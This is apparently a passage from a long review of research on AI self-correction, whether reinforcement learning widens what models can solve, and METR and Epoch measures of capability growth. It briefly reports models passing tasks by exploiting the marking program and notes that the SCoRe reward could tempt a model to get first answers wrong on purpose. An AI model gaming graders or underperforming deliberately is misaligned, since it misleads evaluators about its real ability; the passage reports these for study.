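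The results for programming are more favourable. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, two models from earlier in 2026, on 116 medium and hard competition problems. The reviewing model read each draft once, without running it, and wrote the final program. Each model reviewed both its own drafts and the other's.

| Writer | Reviewer | Right before review | Wrong drafts repaired | Right drafts broken | Right after review |
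|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

GPT-5.5 raised its score from 71.6% to 84.5% just by rereading its code, so models can sometimes correct their own work. Claude, which started at 91.4%, gained nothing from the same procedure. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's drafts, it broke 13 correct programs. Only ten drafts were wrong, so even fixing all of them couldn't have made up for the loss. The reviewer had to write out a complete program every time, which makes unnecessary rewriting easy. Xiang and colleagues suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether to change anything.

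Drafting time may explain why the two models differed. Claude spent an average of 86 seconds on a draft and GPT-5.5 spent 38, so Claude had probably done more of its checking before it submitted the draft. If so, GPT-5.5's gain may have come more from extra thinking than from review itself, and it might have gained as much by thinking longer the first time. Xiang and colleagues did not run GPT-5.5 at its higher effort setting, so the experiment can't settle this. A few of the repairs may also have been trivial. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had kept the grading program from reading GPT-5.5's code, which improved the submission but did not involve finding a bug.

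An outside opinion from a second model is not a reliable check by itself. Reitich asked small models to revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. Without help, the models broke 28 of them. When they also saw material written by another model, they broke 100.

The broadest comparison, in Kadam's *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), covers ten techniques for improving generated code, including Self-Refine, on four models. Each technique used the same number of model calls. The baseline was best-of-n, in which the model writes n independent programs and the scaffold throws out those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. Of the rest, it keeps the one with the fewest warnings from static analysers (tools that look for faults in code without running it). Kadam compared the results on complexity, quality as rated by another model, and two security tests. With four calls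 each, Self-Refine was clearly better than best-of-n in one of 16 comparisons and clearly worse in eight. A separate reviewer agent was better in three and worse in four.

Best-of-n had example tests and analysers to choose with, while Self-Refine had only the model's own criticism. The comparison therefore shows that someone with a few spare calls and an outside check that is easy to run should usually use the calls for fresh attempts, but it doesn't show that criticism is useless.

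Kadam's results on correctness follow the formula quite closely on one benchmark, HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests. Self-Refine lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 96.4% to 89.5% and that of Google's Gemma 4 31B from 96.1% to 85.0%. A smaller Gemma model rose from 89.2% to 91.3%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stayed at about 81.3%. The two models with almost nothing left to repair lost the most. But these models have probably seen the exercises in training, and Kadam notes that this could also explain the losses. On programming contests held after their training, where even Opus 5.5 started at only 69.8%, Self-Refine made no clear difference to any of the four.

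Self-review also didn't help agents with larger tasks. Kadam had agents criticise their work between runs on DeepSWE, a set of 113 problems in whole codebases. Opus 5.5's score fell from 75.2% to 68.5%. Twelve other models' scores changed by −5.8 to +3.1 points, but with so few tasks, most of those changes could be due to chance.

One partial remedy is to revise only the answers that look doubtful. Zhang trained simple classifiers to predict, from features of the first answer such as the model's confidence, whether a revision would help. Qwen2.5 7B got 80.8% of the yes-or-no questions right at first, 72.3% when it always revised, and 86.0% when the classifier decided whether to revise. The classifier did not help Qwen3-Coder on a test of causal reasoning, where the score stayed at 56.1% although always revising would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory. The classifiers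 also learned from answers that had already been marked, so the method relied on an outside check during training.

### Cheap checks and their limits

Optimists can reply that most of this is the wrong test for software. Programmers don't judge code only by reading it. They compile it and run it, which costs almost nothing, and an agent can do the same. (Engineers in other fields have simulators, which are usually slower and less exact.)

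If the tests are complete and correct, they catch every wrong program and never fail a right one, so d = 1 and f = 0. The second term of the formula is then zero, and the change in accuracy is (1 − p)r. This can't be negative, so review with perfect tests never lowers accuracy, however good the first drafts are.

*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) measured how much self-revision depends on an outside check, using models with one to three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A three-billion-parameter Llama model solved 46.7% of HumanEval in one attempt and 57.3% when it could see its test results and revise up to three times. This gain is weak evidence of skill at repair, because the loop used the same tests that decided the score and the study didn't compare revision with an equal number of fresh attempts. The loop stopped as soon as a program passed. When McAndrews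 made it continue, the models broke between 14% and 62% of the programs that had been right at the start, and nearly every round broke more programs than it fixed. This second result is more useful, because it shows that these models depended on the tests to protect their right answers from their own revisions.

The original argument, however, was that a model can find its own errors, and here the tests find them. This reply therefore narrows the claim to places where good tests exist, and good tests are harder to come by than it sounds.

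A failed test shows that a program is wrong but often not why. In McAndrews' experiments on HumanEval, the models fixed 50% to 67% of the crashes caused by an undefined name, where the error message gives the name and the line. When the program ran but returned the wrong result, they fixed only 4% to 24%. GPT-4 had the same difficulty in 2023, misdiagnosing many of its failures even with every test result. Current models are surely better at this. GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its 33 wrong programs without running any of them.

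Passing the tests doesn't prove a program is right, either. Kadam tried a loop that revised code to remove analyser warnings and kept a revision only if it still passed the example tests. On HumanEval+, the final programs failed the hidden tests more often than single attempts did, by 6.2 points for Opus 5.5 and 9.9 for Gemma 4 31B. Newer contest problems showed no such loss, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but passing a few example tests doesn't guarantee that a revision is harmless. Tests also cover only what somebody thought to test. On SusVibes, a benchmark that checks agents' code for both function and security holes, the strongest models' pass rates were about 40 percentage points higher on the functional tests than on the security tests. Human maintainers also reject some changes that pass every test.

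Olausson and colleagues point out that specifications in real projects are often incomplete and that few individual pieces of code come with their own tests. The model can write some, as in Reflexion, but those tests can be wrong too. If each test independently had a 3% chance of expecting the wrong output, the chance that at least one of six tests is wrong would be 1 − 0.97^6, or about 17%. A wrong test will fail a correct program, so adding tests raises the rate of false alarms even as it catches more faults.

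The assumption of independence is optimistic, because a single misreading of the task can affect both the program and all of its tests. The formula's d is lowest for these misreadings, which are also the errors the model is least likely to notice by rereading.

Tests that a model writes for itself are more useful when the expected outputs come from another source. If the task is to translate a program into another language or make it faster, the model can run the old program to get the right output for any input. A new feature has no old program to compare against, so someone who understands its purpose has to specify the right output. Even then, a crash is informative regardless of what output the test expected.

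## Does trained self-review reach new problems, or solve the same ones more reliably?

One way to cope with a lack of good tests is to use the outside check only in training. The model practises on problems with known answers and is rewarded for revising well. After training, it reviews its work without that check.

### Teaching a model to revise

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a method called SCoRe to train a model to review and correct its own work. Before this training, the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, made its answers worse by reviewing them. On MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, 52.6% of its first answers were right, but only 41.4% were right after review.

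The researchers first trained the model to imitate examples of successful revisions. When the examples showed only wrong answers being corrected, the model kept changing right answers to wrong ones. After they added examples of right answers staying right, one version of the model never turned a wrong answer right or a right answer wrong. Another weakness of imitation is that the mistakes in the examples come from an earlier version of the model, and the newly trained one makes different mistakes.

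Reinforcement learning avoids that second weakness, because the model practises on its own current answers. But ordinary reinforcement learning also produced a model that hardly ever changed its mind. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward for its final answer by fixing a flawed draft or by writing the best draft it can and leaving it alone. Nothing in the reward favours fixing. SCoRe guards against this in two stages:

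1. The reward depends only on the second answer, and a penalty keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can then earn more only by revising better.
2. The reward counts both answers, and the second also earns a bonus of α(r₂ − r₁). Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a number that sets the size of the bonus.

With α = 2, for example, repairing a wrong answer earns a bonus of 2, breaking a right one incurs a penalty of 2, and a revision that doesn't affect correctness earns no bonus. In principle a model could exploit this by getting the first answer wrong, because a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 3 in total and two right answers only 2. That doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where 60.0% of first answers were right with or without the bonus.

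The table shows the effect of the training. The last two columns are shares of the wrong and right first answers, calculated from the published totals. The programming results come from an older model, Gemini 1.0 Pro.

| Test | Model | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| MATH | With SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% |
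| HumanEval | Original | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| HumanEval | With SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% |

On mathematics, the model trained with SCoRe mostly learned to leave right answers alone. On programming, it also became almost twice as good at fixing wrong ones. The headline gain of 15.6 points on MATH is the change in the effect of review, which lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward. It is more useful to compare SCoRe with ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers, which produced a model that got 61.8% right at the first attempt. SCoRe's final score was only 2.6 points higher.

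SCoRe beat fresh attempts alone when both used 32 answers per problem and a majority vote. Fresh attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and using half the answers to revise the other half raised it by 10.5. A majority vote depends on how often the right answer comes up, so this is evidence of better reliability. It doesn't show that any problem became solvable for the first time.

### Checking inside the reasoning

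Reasoning models do much of their reviewing in the long reasoning they write before answering, where they can find a mistake and go back. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a well-known early example. During reinforcement learning, a program graded its final answers, and nobody had to show it how to check its work well. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the resulting reasoning habits as arising spontaneously.

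*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing in a model with a trillion parameters. They started from a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, and gave it no human-written solutions. The model began to verify its own work and to try several approaches side by side. Not all of the extra writing was useful, though. Their first method of adding up the reward favoured long answers, and the model wrote more and more even on simple problems it already got right.

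Base models sometimes backtrack without this training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution by the base model Qwen2.5-7B to a problem about how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model gets a negative number, writes that this is impossible, starts again, and eventually reaches the correct answer, 73. So reinforcement learning probably strengthened a behavior the model had already learned in pretraining.

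Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often checking changes a model's answer. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and had another model mark each possible answer in the working. Everything after the first possible answer counted as reflection. More than 90% of reflections confirmed the model's existing answer, and in most cases fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection took up between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that models write) and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

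Kang and colleagues probably understate the value of checking, because they count corrections a model makes before it reaches any answer as part of the first try.

A training experiment in the same paper helps explain why reasoning models improve so much even though their reflections change so little. The researchers trained two small models on worked solutions that stopped at either the first possible answer or the sixth, keeping the total amount of text the same. The models trained on more reflection scored about 4 points higher. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and better corrections for only 0.3.

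Programming shows a similar pattern. *ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, to write a program, look for bugs in it and write a new version, all in one response and without running anything. During training, though, the scaffold ran every version against tests. The model earned reward for a final version that passed all the tests and for each revision that improved the results. It lost reward for revisions that made the results worse or failed to improve a faulty program. It earned more for using fewer reflections, and a response in the wrong format earned nothing.

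| Test | Original model | Trained, without reflection | Trained, with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 70.2% | 81.8% | 82.0% |
| BigCodeBench | 32.6% | 35.0% | 36.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

On all five tests, most of the gain appeared without reflection. On LiveCodeBench, a set of contest problems, training raised the single-attempt score by 14.5 points, and reflection added another 1.9. Even the 1.9 may not come from revision, because the instruction to reflect can also change the first draft, and these scores cover only the final programs. Practice in revising does seem to have helped in training, though, since a version trained only on whether its program passed or failed scored 5.2 points lower on average across three of the harder benchmarks.

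With reflection, the trained model also wrote fewer tokens, averaging 2,215 per HumanEval problem, 47% fewer than the original model's 4,170. On BigCodeBench, it wrote 54% fewer. (The abstract gives the reduction as 40%.) The trained model reflected exactly once on 1,303 of 1,304 tasks, but the reward favours a single reflection, so this doesn't mean that one was always enough.

### Why the base model can catch up

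Any of these scores could rise because the model solves new problems or because it more often solves the ones it already could. Yue and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by giving base models and their trained versions many attempts at each problem, up to 1,024 on some tests.

A made-up example illustrates the finding. Suppose there are 100 problems. The base model has a 10% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems and no chance of solving the other 20. The trained model has a 60% chance per attempt of solving each of 60 problems and no chance of solving the other 40. The table shows how many problems each model would solve at least once.

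| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8 | 28 | 46 | 65 | 80 |
| Trained model | 36 | 58 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With one attempt, the trained model solves far more problems than the base model. Its curve then flattens while the base model's keeps rising, and the two cross at about 14 attempts. In this example, training has made the model much more reliable, but the model has lost the ability to solve 20 problems.

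The real curves were less dramatic. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B on 821 mathematics problems that it didn't train on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, a US school competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a run of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved one that the base model hadn't and missed four that the base model had solved.

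The training method helps explain this. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that in a common form of reinforcement learning, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem and the training scores each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / spread of rewards in the group

If every solution in the group fails, the rewards and their average are all 0, so the advantages are 0 too and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will include a success less than 1% of the time. Training also makes the model's usual successful approaches more common, which can crowd out rarer ones that other problems need.

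Luck may explain part of this result. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working behind correct answers to some of the hardest problems. Both kinds of model had at least one valid solution to most of them. But the solution about the town, which they print as an example of correct reasoning, contains two mistakes. The model adds four numbers to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905, so the mistakes cancel out. Luck can't be the whole explanation, because the curves also crossed in programming, where wrong programs rarely pass a full set of tests by accident.

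Yue and colleagues' claim that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k is also a bit too strong. They compared six training algorithms on the 821 problems, and models trained with three of them scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. Their figures better fit the weaker claim that training left coverage about the same at first, then reduced it as training continued.

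### Replies to the crossing curves

One reply is that exam problems are a poor test for new abilities, because base models were trained on so much mathematics and code that they already have some chance of solving most of these problems. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of artificial puzzles instead. A small Qwen model didn't fully solve any of them in 128 attempts, but it solved the whole family after reinforcement learning in several stages.

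*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the two results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the model's earlier training had not covered the task heavily and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The model had nothing new to learn from problems that were too easy and never solved those that were too hard.

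Others argue that the training was too short. The main example is ProRL, which trains for more steps on a wide mix of tasks and periodically resets the reference model that keeps training from drifting too far. *RL Grokking Recipe* cites ProRL as widening coverage on puzzles that the base model did poorly on. More steps reduced coverage in Yue and colleagues' experiment, which used a single narrow set of problems. So the number of steps is probably not the most important factor.

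The 2026 results on ordinary mathematics mostly favour Yue and colleagues. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a small model got 29 school mathematics problems wrong before training and right afterwards, but the untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a base model solved 20 of 30 problems within 64 attempts and the trained version solved 19. The trained version solved none of the ten problems that the base model had failed, so the team cancelled a longer training run. They note that they had not tested ProRL and that 30 problems is a small sample.

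Tang and colleagues got an intermediate result with their much larger model. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. They interpret this as a period of discovery followed by a longer period in which the model only becomes more reliable. Some of the early rise may have come from the model learning to write out its reasoning step by step, which the base model rarely did.

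Cai and colleagues accept the diagnosis and change the training. They worked in three rounds, with the same steps in each:

1. They gave the model 256 attempts at each practice problem to find the ones at or just beyond its limit.
2. They chose 20 of these, and had the model learn from solutions by a stronger "teacher" model.
3. They ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

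Across five models, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of 0.5 points, while this method raised it by 9.8. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem, 226 became solvable. The total fell only to 350, so about 38 cases that the base models had solved must have become unsolved.

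This is good evidence that a little outside help can get a stuck model to improve, but the model didn't extend its range alone. Yue and colleagues had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions widens coverage. Two of the models also had oddly low scores before training, at most 3.3% on the AIME in one attempt. Kang and colleagues, who tested both, reported scores of 30% to 80% across the models in their study. A likely explanation is that Cai and colleagues set the limit on answer length too low. If so, some problems may have become "solvable" because the models learned to finish sooner.

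Yue and colleagues suggested that agents might be different, because an agent gets new information as it works. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested this with a small model that could search a collection of texts. In the hardest category of questions, the second search depended on the result of the first, as in finding the nationality of a film's director. Within 64 attempts, the agent solved 77 of 100 such questions before reinforcement learning and 81 after it, gaining five and losing one. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the result is weak evidence that training widened the range of questions the agent could solve.

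Zhai and colleagues' comparison with imitation is more convincing. A version of the agent that learned from worked examples of the same training questions solved only 73 problems. The agent trained with reinforcement learning solved nine problems that this version didn't, and missed only one that this version solved.

Part of the disagreement is about how many attempts should count. A language model has some tiny chance of producing almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve almost any problem. Suppose training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2. In 256 attempts, the base model would succeed only about 2.5% of the time, so a researcher would usually count the problem as newly solved after training. A strict critic could say that the model has only become more reliable. An engineer has little reason to care about the difference, because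 generating and checking 10,000 answers is rarely practical.

### Loops that keep what already works

These coverage studies compare ways of training a model, and every attempt in them starts from scratch. Revision can keep the parts of a draft that are right, an advantage these studies don't measure. Suppose a solution has 20 independent parts and the model gets each one right half the time. A fresh attempt gets all 20 right about once in a million tries. If a check shows which parts are wrong and the model redoes only those, it needs an average of two tries per part, or 40 in all. Revision could then make a problem practical to solve even though the model is no better at any single part.

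The advantage disappears if the check shows only that the whole solution failed, because the model then can't reliably choose which parts to keep. It also shrinks when the parts depend heavily on each other, as they often do in engineering.

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a model write, verify and refine solutions to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. With each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, this loop solved five of the six problems and scored about 85.7%. Without the loop, the best of 32 candidate solutions scored 31.6% for Gemini, 21.4% for Grok-4 and 38.1% for GPT-5.

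That is a much larger gain than unaided review usually brings, and the baseline was already stronger than a single attempt. Proofs may suit self-review especially well, because a careful reader can find a gap in the argument on the page. But a low score for the attempt selected from 32 doesn't show that all 32 were wrong, since the selection may have missed a better one. A longer search could also explain part of the gain, unless both methods used the same amount of computing. So the result comes close to showing that revision reached new problems, but confirming it would require a test of coverage with equal computing.

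AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, selects programs by measuring their performance instead of relying on a model's opinion of them. Language models propose changes to a program, the system runs and scores each version, and the better versions become starting points for further changes. One result was a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind reported that the rule had been in use for more than a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. Engineers could score the rule automatically because they had already defined wasted capacity.

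Google DeepMind also tested a version of AlphaEvolve that gave the models the same starting program every time. This version did worse on both mathematical problems in the comparison, which is fairly direct evidence that building on earlier attempts helped, at least when attempts could be scored exactly.

By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that no human had proved. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, and released it. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how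 closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

These proofs show that models can reach new solutions. We still don't know how much refinement contributed, because no published experiment seems to have given the same models an equal budget of fresh attempts. Zvi Mowshowitz also recounts in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge guided the approach until Claude got far ahead of him near the end.

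Fresh attempts alone are very unlikely to have produced the Riemann proof. A later version has 76,000 lines. If each line independently had a 99.99% chance of being right, a complete draft would be free of errors only about once in 2,000 attempts, and for the original 17 million lines the chance would be practically zero. The proof almost certainly relied heavily on checking and repair. But Lean could do the checking, and it rejects every step that doesn't follow, while most engineers' tests are far less thorough.

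## Is the range of software tasks that models complete still growing?

Software has no list of famous open problems like the one in mathematics, so researchers have to test whether new models complete ordinary engineering tasks that older ones could not.

For a while, SWE-bench Verified was good enough to show whether models were completing more software tasks. According to a comment in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the best score was about 64% in spring 2025 and 75% by August. By the time the best score reached 80.9%, it had almost no room left to rise, because the benchmark's faulty tests put the practical ceiling at about 84%. The remaining gap was smaller than the margin of error, which is roughly 3.5 points either way for a score near 80% on 500 problems.

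### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses tasks of very different lengths, from a few seconds to about 30 hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed at a stated rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

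1. METR collects tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions and a program that marks the result as a pass or a fail. The set that METR used in early 2026 has 228 tasks.
2. Skilled people do the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If there are no usable times, METR relies on an estimate.
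3. METR puts the model in a scaffold and runs it several times on every task, usually six or eight. Reviewers check for runs in which the model passed by exploiting the marking program.
4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
5. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

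The curve has this form:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For P to be 80%, (t/h)^k must equal 1/4, so t = h × (1/4)^(1/k). Suppose h is 12 hours and k is 0.6. The 80% horizon is then 12 × 0.099, or about 1.2 hours. The same curve gives these chances for tasks of other lengths:

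| Human time | 20 seconds | 5 minutes | 1.2 hours | 12 hours | 24 hours | 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 99% | 95% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 20% |

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, is close to the example. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 70 minutes.

The horizon measures how hard a task is, and a model usually completes its tasks in much less time than a person would. METR's testers started without knowing the code, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already works on the project might need far less time.

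### From four minutes to at least sixteen hours

The table gives the 50% horizons of some leading models since GPT-4. Most of the figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | About 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 hours |
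| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 180-fold, or seven and a half doublings, in 35 months. The uncertainty is large. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours, and its earlier interval for GPT-4 was 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. But even if GPT-4 belongs at the top of its range and Opus 4.6 at the bottom of its own, the horizon still grew more than 40-fold, so measurement error can't explain the rise, at least on these tasks.

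The most recent steps in the series are much less certain than the overall trend. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that the task set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably, which left too few tasks beyond its reach to show where its limit lay. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is better than earlier models, but that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real. Mythos Preview's limit is even harder to measure. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that it completed some tasks of roughly 16 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours on this task set unreliable.

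The exact number of hours also depends on choices that have little to do with long tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Occasional failures on trivial tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing the public tasks lowered the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a few public machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks.

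The doubling time, which is how long the longest horizon takes to double, is steadier, but it also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for models since 2024. METR thinks the change came from a slightly different mix of difficulty in the new tasks.

A new version with much longer tasks came out on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about a tenfold increase per year. This is between the earlier figures of 131 days (4.3 months) and 89 days (2.9 months). Because the tasks differ, the comparison is not good evidence that growth has sped up or slowed down, but there is no sign that it has stopped. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot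 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR also added more open-ended tasks and that models remain weaker on work that requires judgement.

### A second measure

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines the results of many benchmarks and doesn't use the time humans take to complete tasks. It relies on the same kind of statistics that lets examiners compare students who took different exams. Each model gets a capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which determines how quickly results on that benchmark improve as capability rises. A computer looks for the values that best reproduce all the published results.

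If an old model took benchmark A, a new model took a harder benchmark B, and a third model took both, the index can use the third model's results to compare the other two. The index can therefore keep rising after models have no room left to improve on an older benchmark, as happened with SWE-bench Verified. However, its points have no everyday meaning.

In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In September, Epoch AI had estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

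*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that about five points on Epoch's index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the rule comes from models that METR had already measured. It does show that two rather different methods rank models similarly, though results for individual models can differ. Mythos Preview looked like a leap on METR's chart but was not far off the trend on Epoch's index.

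Some evidence suggests that progress has also sped up inside Anthropic. Four METR researchers who spent 11 weeks there estimated that capability had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. They used the company's own version of the index, which includes unreleased models. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think that faster growth in spending and other inputs may explain much of the increase. If so, progress is fast partly because it is getting more expensive, which is a reason to doubt that the pace will last but doesn't make it stagnation.

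### Contrived tasks and a small group of testers

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin doubts that METR's chart measures anything of substance. Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, as METR itself had said. A program has to be able to mark them, so they leave little room for judgement. The agent doesn't have to deal with other people or agents, single mistakes rarely ruin the result, and the environment doesn't change while the agent works. METR had scored the tasks for "messiness" on 16 such factors. On the messier half, no model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time.

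The low score on messy work was a fair warning about models' ability in March 2025, when the original study came out and the best time horizon was about an hour. It doesn't show that models have since stopped improving on such work. The best evidence on that comes from inside companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on OpenAI's own two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. So models do less well in real work than their time horizons suggest, but they are improving there too.

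Witkin also worries that models may have memorised solutions, and estimates that about a third of the tasks in the largest part of the original set had solutions on the internet. When METR later dropped the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, though Opus 4.6's changed much more. This partly answers the objection, but METR counts fewer public tasks than Witkin does, so some of the tasks it kept may resemble material that models saw in training.

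The other complaints are about the testers. METR recruited them largely through its employees' professional contacts and got about three successful attempts per task. It paid them by the hour, with bonuses for speed and success, and Witkin argues that the hourly pay gave them a reason to work slowly.

If Witkin is right and every task takes half as long as METR recorded, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 6 hours instead of 12, and GPT-4's would be 2 minutes instead of 4. The growth between them would still be 180-fold, because an error that changes all task times by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time. Only an error that differs between short and long tasks can change the trend, and it would have to be enormous to flatten it. If METR had got the short tasks right but made the long ones three times too long, Opus 4.6's horizon would be 4 hours, the growth would be 60-fold, and the doubling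 time would be a little under six months.

METR treats the time humans take on each task as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the actual data, allowing for the small number of attempts, people who tried and failed, and tasks whose length was only an estimate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

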